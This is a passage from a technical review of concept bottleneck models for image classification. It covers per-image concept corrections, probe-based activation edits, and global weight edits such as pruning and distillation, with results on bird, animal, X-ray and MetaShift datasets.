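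A model trained so that corrections do less harm can achieve this by responding less to every correction. Lai and colleagues tested this on breast ultrasound images, where the concepts were standard descriptors of a lesion, such as its margin and orientation. One training method minimised the average loss over possible corrections and another minimised the worst case. Both started from the same uncorrected predictions. In all 21 comparisons, the worst-case method reduced harm but reduced the benefit of corrections by even more, so its corrected predictions were worse.

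A model can also look better because its initial predictions are poor. Suppose corrections reduce one model's loss from 0.9 to 0.5 and another's from 0.6 to 0.4. The first has twice the intervenability, but the second makes better predictions before and after the corrections. Lai and colleagues found a real case on the CUB bird dataset, where a penalty on harm reduced harm for all 80 concept sets they tried. The models' overall loss still rose for all 80, almost entirely because their predictions were worse before correction. Reports of intervenability should therefore include the loss before and after the edits.

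### Fine-tuning the original head

If edits barely change a network's predictions, the builder can train the original head to respond to them. In the version that Laguna and colleagues tested, only the head's weights $\psi$ change:

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(g_{\psi}(z'), y)\big].$$

For each batch of labelled images, the procedure computes the activations and concept scores, replaces a random half of the scores with the true labels, and searches for activations that match the edited scores. It then trains the head to predict the right answer from these edited activations. They contain more accurate concept information than the originals, so the head can reduce its loss by relying more on the directions that the probe reads.

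The layers before the head stay the same, so the activations remain usable for other tasks and the probe remains valid. Laguna and colleagues also give a more general objective,

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}(g(z), y) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(g(z'), y),$$

which includes the loss on unedited activations and lets the earlier layers change too. The probe would then need retraining as the activations shifted, and they left this version for future work. Their tested version sets $\beta = 1$, so nothing in its loss directly protects the network's accuracy on unedited inputs.

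Fine-tuning gives up one of the main advantages of a probe, because the network's weights change and it needs testing again.

### Results on simulated data, photographs and X-rays

Laguna and colleagues trained linear probes and tuned the heads on a separate set of examples with concept labels, which the table calls the labelled set. They then edited concepts on test data, using the true labels as corrections. The sizes of the labelled sets follow from how they split each dataset.

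| Data | Concepts | Labelled set | Edits before tuning | Edits after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, complete concepts | 30 | 10,000 | Helped, but less than in a bottleneck model | Helped about as much as in a bottleneck model |
| Simulated, incomplete concepts | 30 of 120 | 10,000 | Helped | Helped more |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 85 | About 7,500 | Helped | Helped more, with better results than bottleneck models |
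| CIFAR-10, labels from CLIP | 143 | 10,000 | Helped | Helped more |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 13 | About 5,400 | Did not help | Helped, with better results than a bottleneck model |

The simulated data come from randomly generated functions that turn 1,500 input numbers into concepts and the concepts into a yes-or-no answer. In the complete version, 30 concepts determine the answer, as a bottleneck model assumes. In the incomplete version, the answer depends on 120 concepts, but the probe has labels for only 30. The ordinary network did better than the bottleneck model here because it could use information that the 30 concepts lack. Edits made the post-hoc concept bottleneck less accurate, possibly because its concept scores carried extra information about the answer that was lost when the true labels replaced them.

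The CIFAR-10 test shows that surrogate labels can be good enough for edits to help. The test used a network taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion. This network was too large for Laguna and colleagues to retrain as a bottleneck model, but they could tune a small head on top of it.

The X-ray result is the most informative because it comes closest to the intended use. The network had to predict whether a scan shows any finding. A scan with a fracture or pneumonia has one by definition, so the true concept values nearly determine the answer. Editing in those values still didn't improve the untuned network's predictions, which suggests that they may not depend much on what the probe reads. The result was the same on CheXpert, a set of X-rays from another hospital.

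Tuning made the edits effective on both sets of X-rays, and on MIMIC-CXR it improved the predictions even without edits.

| Predictions without edits (AUROC) | Original network | Tuned for intervenability |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, complete concepts | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.879 | 0.873 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.789 | 0.808 |

Training on additional patients does not seem to explain the X-ray gain, because two other ways of fine-tuning on the same patients reduced the AUROC, to 0.785 when the network also had to predict the concepts and to 0.773 when its head received them as extra inputs. The tuned network's probabilities were also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.314 instead of 0.444.

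Tuning doesn't always preserve accuracy. On the CUB bird dataset, the tuned network was noticeably less accurate than the original without concept edits. Laguna and colleagues attribute this drop to a weak link between the concepts and the network's activations.

### How many labels, which concepts and which probe

Labelling thousands of X-rays is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues also tried smaller labelled sets on the simulated data. With only 50 labelled examples, 0.5% of the original set, tuned networks still benefited from edits. Post-hoc bottlenecks lost much more of their benefit as the set shrank. Fifty labelled X-rays may not be enough, because most chest findings are rare, while each simulated concept is present in half of the examples.

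A doctor won't correct every concept on every scan, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial benchmarks for concept bottlenecks, limits the number of concepts a user may change on each image. The order of the corrections matters under this limit.

A simple rule is to start with the concepts about which the probe is least certain. Laguna and colleagues draw concepts at random, with the chance of drawing concept $k$ first proportional to

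$$\frac{1}{|q_k(z) - 0.5| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For the bear, this gives about 8.2 for "muscular body" and 4.3 for "water", so the user would start with "muscular body" about 65% of the time.

On the animal photographs, predictions improved faster with this rule than with a random order. On the simulated data the rule made no difference, because all the concepts there are about equally hard to predict and equally useful. On the bird photographs, Hoffmann and colleagues always corrected the most uncertain concept next. An ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy, averaged over the course of the corrections, was 95.5% with this method and 89.3% with a random order. They also cite earlier work in which halving the error took an average of 12 corrections with the uncertain concepts first and 43 in random order.

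Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones on both the animal photographs and the simulated data. One likely reason is that adding a concept with a linear probe moves every activation in the same direction, while with a nonlinear probe the direction can vary with the image. The risk is that a more flexible probe allows more ways to raise its score for a concept through changes that have little to do with that concept.

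### Updating related concepts

A correction to one concept is often evidence about others. If the bear is more muscular than the probe predicted, it probably also has larger claws. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, however, editing one score leaves the others unchanged, so the user has to correct related mistakes one by one.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) addresses this by predicting a joint distribution over the concept logits. For each image, the model outputs a mean for every logit and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose entry $\Sigma_{jk}$ describes how concepts $j$ and $k$ vary together. When the user changes the logit of concept $k$ from its mean $\mu_k$ to $\eta_k'$, the expected logit of concept $j$ becomes

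$$\mu_j' = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{jk}}{\Sigma_{kk}}\,(\eta_k' - \mu_k).$$

This is the standard formula for updating a multivariate normal distribution when one of its variables becomes known. With several corrections, matrices replace the fraction.

Suppose the bear model has a third concept, "large claws", with a logit of −0.4 and therefore a score of 0.40. Suppose also that the variance of "muscular body" is 1 and its covariance with "large claws" is 0.6. Raising the "muscular body" logit from −0.5 to 1.5 then raises the "large claws" logit by $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, to 0.8, and its score to 0.69. If "muscular body" has zero covariance with "water", the "water" score stays the same.

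An activation edit also changes related concepts, but for a different reason. With linear probes, the shortest move that raises the logit of concept $k$ by 1 changes the logit of concept $j$ by

$$\frac{w_j \cdot w_k}{w_k \cdot w_k},$$

where $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the probe's directions for the two concepts. For "water" and "muscular body" this is −0.6, which is why the river faded when the bear became more muscular. The formula resembles the covariance rule, but it depends on the angle between two probe directions. Nothing guarantees that this angle matches how the concepts occur together in real images.

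Training a stochastic model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Hoffmann and colleagues add the covariance to an existing bottleneck model. They freeze the model, reuse its concept predictions as the means, and train only a small module that outputs $\Sigma$. They also tried training this module on examples with corrected concepts. The results below are for the CUB bird dataset, with the most uncertain concepts corrected first.

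| Model | Accuracy without corrections | Average accuracy over the corrections | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 95.5% | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic, from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 8,134 s |
| Added covariance module | 68.4% | 96.8% | 740 s |
| Added module, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 14,084 s |

Training the added module takes about a tenth of the time needed to train a stochastic model, if the bottleneck model already exists. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which would be useful if a regulator had already approved the model.

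The averages count the hundredth correction as much as the first, which makes them less decisive. After a few corrections, which is the realistic case, the stochastic model trained from scratch did better than the added module. Training the module with corrections also made its accuracy depend on how people make the corrections. Its average accuracy fell from 97.1% to 90.4% when the corrections used the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues instead of the near-certain values from its training. (The 97.1% comes from a separate comparison of the rules.) With corrections in random order, it was 88.5%, slightly below the ordinary bottleneck's 89.3%.

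Hoffmann and colleagues tested only this dataset, which is a favourable case. Its concepts are labelled per species, so the attributes are strongly related and together identify the species. Marcou and colleagues confirm that a linear classifier given the true values of all 112 attributes is 100% accurate.

*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learns a graph of related concepts and uses it, instead of covariance, to spread each correction to other concepts. This takes a single pass through the model, while an earlier method based on energy functions needs a repeated search.

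Marcou and colleagues apply the same update formula to a residual's unnamed variables, so that the residual doesn't keep supporting the old answer after a correction. To make sure the concepts still matter, they add a training loss on the model's answer when all the concepts have their true values and the residual variables are updated to match.

The tested model kept only 22 of the 112 concepts for the birds and 9 of the 85 for the animals.

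| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Residual stochastic bottleneck | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The residual makes up for the missing concepts, and correcting the concepts still improves accuracy. When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose above 90%. A linear classifier reaches only 84.9% from the true concepts alone, so the model was combining the corrections with information from the residual.

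The extra training loss is essential when the residual is large. Without it, corrections improved accuracy with 20 residual variables but hardly changed it with 500, no matter how many concepts were corrected, because the head could get the answer from the residual. With the extra loss, corrections worked about equally well at both sizes.

The method's covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of variables, and correcting a concept barely affects the residual if the model predicts little covariance between the two. On the animal photographs, the first few corrections made the other concept scores slightly less accurate before further corrections improved them.

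### Do the concept names matter?

An edit might improve a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to what the concepts mean. For example, raising several scores could just make its predictions more decisive. Shi and colleagues tested for this with a permuted-concept control on their multimodal bottleneck.

The edit raises the score of every concept that an object detector has labelled as present in the image. Each score increases by half of $\delta$, the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept scores. The control applies the same increase to the wrong concepts, by shuffling which label goes with which score. This shuffling preserves the number of raised scores per image and the overall frequency of the concepts.

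| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Raise present concepts by $0.5\delta$ | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| The same, with permuted concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Raise present concepts by $\delta$ | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Raise present concepts by $2\delta$ | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Replace all scores with 0 or 1 | 49.4% | 58.6% |

Permuting the concepts removes the benefit on ImageNet and turns it into a large loss on CUB, so the improvement depends on raising the right scores.

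But this doesn't establish that the scores match their names, because the detector looks only for concepts listed for the image's true class. Raising the detected concepts therefore favours the right answer even if the individual scores mean little. Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that this effect is large. When they removed all the concepts outside the list used for each image, without raising any scores, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5%. Permuting the concepts destroys the class information along with the names, so a stricter control would shuffle the labels only among images of the same class.

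The table also shows that stronger edits can do more harm than good. On ImageNet, the mildest edit fixed 41% of the wrong answers and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. Raising the scores by $2\delta$ fixed 53% of the wrong answers but made 17% of the right ones wrong, and accuracy fell because most answers were right to begin with. Replacing every score with a yes-or-no label did the most damage. This discards the differences in strength between concepts and treats everything the detector missed as absent.

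### Corrections made by people

The corrections in these experiments come from stored labels, and people may be less accurate or may use the edits differently. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested score edits with users in two studies. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, with a bottleneck model as a second opinion. The model was right about 70% of these images. The participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the suggested diagnosis change. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack, and most could see some form of concept explanation.

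Many participants didn't edit anything. Seven of the 12 dermatology participants made 93 edits in total, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. In the Blackjack study, 23 of the 52 people who had sliders made 243 edits, and 29 of these changed the suggested move.

Furby and colleagues count an edit as a correction only if the user moved the concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. By this measure, 45 of the 93 dermatology edits and 160 of the 243 Blackjack edits were other kinds of adjustment, such as moving a slider back and forth to see how the model would respond.

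Participants agreed with the model more often when they could see its concepts, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Showing the concepts without sliders had a similar effect on accuracy. With only 120 diagnoses, the dermatology study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Furby and colleagues also found that edits often increased people's trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted.

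## Using human knowledge to change the model for all inputs

The corrections in the previous section apply to one image at a time. If a concept head counts water as evidence against a grizzly bear, a user who corrects one photo of a bear in a river will have to correct the next one too, because the fault is in the head's weights. Changing those weights is a global edit, meaning that it affects the model's answers for every input.

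In the bear example, the head's logit for grizzly is 3 × "muscular body" − 2 × "water", which gives the photo a 0.42 probability of being a grizzly. A person who knows that bears fish in rivers may decide that water should not count against a bear and set the water weight to 0. The logit becomes 3 × 0.378 = 1.13 and the probability of grizzly rises to 0.76, although the concept scores stay the same.

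The edit also changes the answers for otters. Suppose a photo of an otter in a river scores 0.1 for "muscular body" and 0.9 for "water". Before the edit, its grizzly logit is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5, a probability of 0.18. Afterwards, the logit is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57, so the model classifies the otter as a grizzly. It now classifies every animal as a grizzly, because the only remaining term can't be negative. Adding a constant of −1 would make both answers right (0.53 for the bear and 0.33 for the otter), but that constant doesn't follow from the belief about bears and water.

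### Pruning and rescaling

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the removal of a concept pruning. Each class has its own weights, so a user can prune "dog" from the class "table" without affecting the class "dog". For a pruned concept $i$, the new weight is simply

$$\tilde w_i = 0.$$

Pruning a large positive weight lowers the class's logit relative to the others, so the model may stop choosing that class. The second rule, prune and normalise, compensates by enlarging the weights that remain. If $P$ is the set of pruned positive weights and $R$ the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

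$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{j \in P} |w_j|}{\sum_{j \in R} |w_j|}\right).$$

Suppose the positive weights for "table" are 2 for "dog", 1.2 for "wood" and 0.8 for "legs", which add up to 4. After pruning "dog", the other two add up to 2, so the factor is 1 + 2/2 = 2. The new weights are 2.4 for "wood" and 1.6 for "legs", and the total is 4 again. Neither rule needs any images, which is useful when the training data are no longer available or the builder has no data from the place where the model will be used.

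### Experiments with misleading backgrounds

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the rules on MetaShift, a collection of photos sorted by what else appears in them. In one scenario, every training photo of a table contained a dog, while the test photos of tables had no dogs. The researchers built ten such scenarios, each with five classes, and pruned the concept they knew to be misleading. For comparison, they fine-tuned the head on images from the test domain.

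| Average accuracy | No edit | Prune | Prune and normalise | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| Concepts plus residual | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Without a residual, pruning and normalising achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning, using no new data. Normalising matters a lot. Pruning alone reduced accuracy in three of the ten scenarios, whereas pruning and normalising improved it in eight and left it unchanged in two. (The ten individual results for pruning alone average 0.677, slightly less than the 0.686 in the summary.) The best result was for cars that appeared with cats in training and with dogs in testing, where accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.84, matching fine-tuning.

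In practice nobody tells the user which concept is misleading. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models in nine scenarios. In each scenario, the volunteers saw the classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They chose which concepts to remove and saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

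| Edit | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.642 |
| Random pruning of the same number | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Pruning by users | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Greedy pruning, guided by test accuracy | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Fine-tuning on the test domain | 0.824 | 0.856 |

These are accuracies on the affected class. Each of the 30 people improved this accuracy on average, and 26 of them did so in at least six of the nine scenarios. Random pruning made the models worse, so the gain must come from the users' choices. Without a residual, people beat the greedy search in three of the nine scenarios. The difference was largest in the scenario where the training cars all stood in snow, where people reached 0.777 and the greedy search 0.737. The greedy search removes whichever concept helps most at each step, so it can miss a good combination.

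An edit could raise accuracy on one class just by making the model choose that class more often, as happened with the bear and the otter. The snow scenario results suggest that this was not the main effect there. With a residual, accuracy on cars rose from 64.0% to 80.7%, and accuracy over all five classes rose from 78.4% to 81.6%. With equal numbers of test images per class, this means the other four classes lost only about 0.2 points on average.

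*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) later repeated the experiment with a worse outcome. It limited a linear concept head to an average of ten concepts per class and pruned misleading concepts in six MetaShift scenarios, without retraining. Overall accuracy fell from about 0.850 to 0.781. In one scenario, the head had recognised beds entirely by the cats on them, so pruning "cat" reduced accuracy on beds to zero, even though the belief that a cat is not part of a bed was correct.

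### How a removed cue survives

The residual term makes pruning less effective because it takes the whole activation as input. Setting the weight of "dog" to zero doesn't change the residual, which may still detect dogs. In the bear example the residual was $0.5z_1 + 0.25z_2$. A step of length 1 along the "water" direction, $(-0.6, 0.8)$, changes it by −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so water still counts slightly against grizzly after the edit. The builder could also subtract the part of the residual that points along "water", which leaves $0.44z_1 + 0.33z_2$. How well this works depends on how accurate the probe's direction for water is.

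In the controlled experiment, the residual cut the gain from pruning and normalising from 0.094 to 0.056, but in the user study it made almost no difference. The two experiments used different concept lists, and perhaps the ConceptNet list in the user study left less for the residual to capture.

The remaining concepts can also contain information about the cue. The same step along the "water" direction lowers the logit of "muscular body" by 0.6, so a head that uses only "muscular body" still responds to water.

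Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested what happens when users remove every concept they consider irrelevant to the task. Waterbirds, one of their two datasets, combines pictures of birds with backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. The hardest cases are the exceptions, such as a waterbird on land. The other dataset is a version of MetaShift with cats and dogs, where the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Six computer science students marked the concepts to remove, as did the language model GPT-3.5. The table gives the accuracy of post-hoc concept bottlenecks on the worst-performing group of images.

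| Treatment | Waterbirds, students | Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | MetaShift, students | MetaShift, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.8% | 25.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Remove concepts | 13.9% | 2.5% | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| Remove, then retrain the head | 33.2% | 38.0% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Remove, then retrain with CBDebug | 51.9% | 58.3% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

Removal alone did harm in all four cases. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that these heads use only 10 to 30 concepts and rely so heavily on the background that little remains without it. After ordinary retraining, the heads relied on other background concepts instead. When users had removed concepts such as "beach" and "lake", the retrained head used "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

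Their own method, CBDebug, changes the training data to stop this. It first records each training image's scores for the removed concepts, together with its class. It then makes a copy of this table with the classes shuffled, so that in the copy the background no longer predicts the class. A classifier learns to distinguish real rows from shuffled ones. If it gives a row a probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight

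$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}.$$

A waterbird on land is rare in the real data and more common in the shuffled copy, so it might have $\eta = 0.8$ and a weight of 4. An image with $\eta = 0.4$ has a weight of 0.67. CBDebug also blends pictures of the removed concepts, such as bamboo, into the images with low weights without changing their labels. Retraining the head on these data led it to use features of the birds themselves, such as a duck-like body.

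The results vary widely between runs. With the students' edits on Waterbirds, CBDebug had a standard deviation of 16 points. The reweighting step alone did slightly better than the full method on Waterbirds but worse on MetaShift. Still, the improvement over plain retraining is large on Waterbirds. The users supplied only a list of unwanted concepts, and the method used it to choose which training images to give more weight.

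### Writing the edit back into the original network

All these edits change the concept head, so the original network keeps its old behaviour. Yet the original network is often the better classifier. On the CUB bird photographs, Xiong and colleagues found that it identified 62.4% of the birds, compared with 54.5% for a concept bottleneck and 58.2% for a post-hoc bottleneck with a residual. Their method, CBM-HNMU, uses a concept head only for editing, then trains the original network to imitate the edited head.

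The method first counts how often the network confuses each pair of classes on a labelled validation set, then selects the classes with the most confusion. For one network trained on 102 kinds of flower, it selected seven, including bougainvillea, sword lily and sweet pea. The remaining steps are meant to leave the other classes unaffected.

Next, it scores the concepts. GPT-3.5 writes the list of concepts, and a separate method called CRAFT finds the visual patterns that the network's hidden layer responds to in each image, using the kind of non-negative factorisation described earlier. CLIP compares the resulting image patches with the concept texts. If CRAFT gives $n$ patches $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for image $i$, the score for concept $j$ with text $t_j$ is

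$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} f_{\text{img}}(v_m) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(t_j),$$

where $f_{\text{img}}$ and $f_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's two encoders. The hidden layer therefore determines which patches count, but CLIP decides what they show. A score for "purple petals" is evidence that the network responded to that part of the flower, and weaker evidence that it responded to the colour.

CBM-HNMU then fits a linear concept head to predict the original network's outputs for the confused classes from these scores. Training on those outputs instead of the true labels should make the head reproduce the network's confusion, so that the next step can look for the concepts responsible.

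A concept can do harm by lowering the logit of the true class or by raising the logit of a wrong one. Xiong and colleagues measure both using the gradient of the head's output with respect to its weights. For a linear head this gradient is just the concept score, and the two measures for class $k$ and concept $j$ reduce to

$$H^{-}_{kj} = -\sum_{i:\, y_i = k} w_{kj}\, s_{ij}^2, \qquad H^{+}_{kj} = \sum_{i:\, \hat y_i = k \neq y_i} w_{kj}\, s_{ij}^2,$$

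where $y_i$ is the true class and $\hat y_i$ the head's prediction. The first sum runs over images that belong to class $k$, and the second over images that the head wrongly assigns to it. For the bear photo, "water" has $H^{-} = 2 \times 0.731^2 = 1.07$ and "muscular body" has $-3 \times 0.378^2 = -0.43$, so "water" is the harmful concept. The method takes the concepts with the highest positive values from each list and sets their weights for that class to zero.

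These measures capture the harm a weight does but not its benefits. The negative weight on water also keeps the head from classifying otters as grizzlies, and neither sum for grizzly includes that benefit. Removing such a weight can create new mistakes, as in the example at the start of this section.

The last step transfers the edit to the original network by distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities. The target probabilities come from the edited concept head for the confused classes and from a frozen copy of the network for all other classes. Suppose the network gives grizzly and otter a combined probability of 0.7 and all other animals 0.3. If the edited head splits the 0.7 between grizzly and otter 76 to 24, the targets are 0.53 for grizzly, 0.17 for otter and the original 0.3 for the rest. The actual method also softens the probabilities. The network trains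 on these targets for ten passes through the validation images, with a very small learning rate.

Xiong and colleagues applied the method to three networks on five datasets and to three more networks on three of those datasets. Accuracy rose in all 24 cases, usually by about one percentage point. The largest gain was from 80.92% to 83.56% on CIFAR-10, and the smallest from 72.38% to 72.55% on CIFAR-100. On the flower images, the method corrected 34 of one network's test mistakes, 25 of which involved the selected classes. Gains were fairly stable when the method edited fewer than a quarter of the classes at once, but fell sharply when it edited all of them.

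In one example, the network had misclassified a sword lily as a bougainvillea. The method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", since the centres of the two flowers look alike. After distillation, the network classified the image correctly, and the importance of the matching visual pattern fell from 0.11 to 0.05. This example was selected, but it suggests that editing a named concept can affect the corresponding pattern in the network.

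### How much depends on which concepts are removed

Xiong and colleagues also removed random concepts and distilled the result back into the network with the same settings. The table gives the gain over the original network in percentage points.

| Network and dataset | Chosen concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 1.08 | 0.44 |
| NFResNet50, birds | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 0.31 | 0.12 |
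| ViT-Small, flowers | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| ViT-Small, birds | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 1.06 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Xiong and colleagues emphasise that removing the chosen concepts improved the network more than removing random ones every time, by an average of 0.42 points. But removing random concepts also improved it every time, by about two fifths as much on average, so this part of the gain does not depend on removing the right concepts. It may come from the extra training on validation images, or from the softened targets, which can make a network less overconfident. Distilling the concept head back into the network with no concepts removed would measure this effect directly.

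Even the remaining 0.42 points may be slightly too high. Xiong and colleagues recommend removing 10 to 100 concepts and adjusting the number according to the effect, and they report the best value from several experiments. The random edits used settings tuned for the chosen edits.

Xiong and colleagues also ran a user study with 30 paid volunteers who had no special expertise. The volunteers saw typical images from pairs of confused classes and rated whether each removed concept was a cue for the true class, a cue for the wrong class, or related to both. All three average ratings were above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first two were nearly equal. They conclude that the removed concepts are the ones that also mislead people. The ratings suggest that these concepts fit both classes, but the volunteers didn't rate the concepts that the method kept. Many of those might fit both classes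 too, since the classes are similar by design.

### Human beliefs or labelled mistakes

Xiong and colleagues object that editing a post-hoc bottleneck by hand depends heavily on what people already believe and can't correct biases in the underlying network. Their method avoids both problems by choosing concepts automatically and changing the network itself.

However, automatic selection needs labelled examples of the model's mistakes. If every table in both the training and validation images stands next to a dog, then "dog" helps the model recognise tables, and no measure of harm computed from those images will flag it. A person can recognise that the concept is wrong before the first table without a dog appears. The MetaShift experiments simulate this situation, where human knowledge is most useful. There is less reason to rely on people's beliefs when plenty of labelled images are available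 from where the model will be used, and fine-tuning on those images worked better than pruning.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) finds misleading concepts automatically, without labels for the misleading feature. The method takes a training step that would correct the model's mistakes and observes how the concept activations change. A misleading concept tends to become more active when the step corrects a missed example of the class and less active when it corrects a false alarm, while genuine features of the class change more evenly. Suppressing the misleading concepts it found substantially improved accuracy for the worst-performing groups on Waterbirds and on celebrity faces. The method still needs class labels and examples the model gets wrong.

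Automatic selection can also work better than a person's list. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removed background concepts from CLIP on Waterbirds and got better results for waterbirds on land than SpLiCE, an earlier method in which people picked concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" by hand. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic selection, because SpLiCE edits only the last layer and the newer method also edits earlier ones.

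Whether to remove a concept can depend on where the model will be used as well as on what the concept means. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may want to keep a concept that is not part of the object if it is likely to remain useful. If a wildlife camera is placed at a river where bears never come, water is evidence against a bear, and removing the water concept will make the model less accurate.

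### Asking people and language models for edits

The people in these studies were not experts in the models' subject areas. Machine learning researchers edited classifiers of everyday objects, and computer science students judged which concepts matter for telling birds apart. So the results don't show how well an ornithologist or a dermatologist would do.

The students' agreement depended on the form of the question. When Enouen and Galhotra showed them image patches from a different kind of model, two students judging the same model agreed on 97.9% of their choices for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift. When the students saw only concept names, agreement fell to 51.4% and 44.8%. A name like "green primary color" could refer to a bird's feathers or to the forest behind it, while a patch shows which one the model responds to.

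GPT-3.5 is cheaper to ask than people, and it marked more concepts for removal. With CBDebug, its choices gave better results than the students' on Waterbirds and slightly worse results on MetaShift, roughly a tie given the variation between runs. With removal alone, its longer list left the Waterbirds model with only 2.5% accuracy on the worst group. Enouen and Galhotra warn that inaccurate or malicious feedback can also undo the benefit of their method.

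A model that can see the image might propose a finer edit than deleting a concept. Schrodi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a misclassified image, the concepts that contributed most to the decision, and their weights, and asked it to change the weights so that the answer became correct without affecting other images. In one case, their concept bottleneck had classified an electric ray as a stingray, with logits of 1.65 for electric ray and 1.97 for stingray. The concept "blue dotted ray skin" had a score of 2.45 and a weight of 0.36 for electric ray. Raising this weight to 0.50 would add 0.34 to the electric ray logit, just enough to correct the answer. But it would add the same amount to that logit for any other image with the same concept score, including an image of a stingray.

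GPT-4o's proposed changes were often too strong and made the model misclassify images that it had previously got right. Schrodi and colleagues therefore multiplied each change by a factor between 0 and 1 and searched for the best factor. They ran this search on the test set and describe the result as an upper bound on what the edit can achieve. Searching on the training set gave similar results and always corrected the original mistake, but sometimes caused errors on other images. The study shows only two corrected examples, so it demonstrates that such edits are possible, but not that they improve a model overall.

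Shi and colleagues describe an edit with the same risk. Their multimodal bottleneck wrongly predicted "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photo contained no such sign. Setting that concept's weight for the barbershop class to zero corrects the prediction. If the user keeps this change for all images, the model loses good evidence for real barbershops that have such a sign. A mistake on one image may mean that the concept score was wrong there, in which case the user should correct the score rather than the weight.

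### Letting data overrule a bad suggestion

Another approach treats a language model's knowledge as a prior, a starting belief that data can overturn. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) do this in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* to build a concept bottleneck from scratch instead of editing a finished one. Their method, BC-LLM, starts with a few concepts and repeatedly tries to replace one of them.

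Each round splits the labelled data at random into two parts, $S$ and the rest, $S^c$. The language model sees a summary of $S$, including the key phrases that best predict the answer, and proposes replacement concepts as questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?". It then answers each question for every example. In the simplest version, with one proposal per round, the method accepts the new concept with probability

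$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S, \text{new concepts}, X)}{p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S, \text{old concepts}, X)}\right\},$$

where $X$ is the inputs and $y$ the true answers. If the new set of concepts makes the answers in $S^c$ more probable, the method always accepts it. If it makes them a quarter as probable, the method accepts it one time in four, which lets the search leave a set of concepts that is good but not the best.

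Splitting the data is essential. A language model that saw no data would propose many irrelevant concepts, and the method would waste time testing them. If it saw all the data, the standard formula would accept every proposal, because it would assume the language model had already weighed the evidence. Holding back part of the data lets the method reject a proposal that sounds plausible but predicts badly. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method converges on the best set of concepts as the amount of data grows, even when the language model's prior is poor or inconsistent. With limited data, a bad prior can still affect the result, since the method can only test concepts that the language model proposes.

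BC-LLM averaged 68.0% accuracy on 37 tasks of telling related bird species apart, although its language model was not told that the images showed birds. A bottleneck using human-annotated features averaged 65.8%, and an ordinary network averaged 66.4%. These differences are well within the margins of error. A bottleneck with concepts that a language model had listed without looking at the data averaged only 55.5%.

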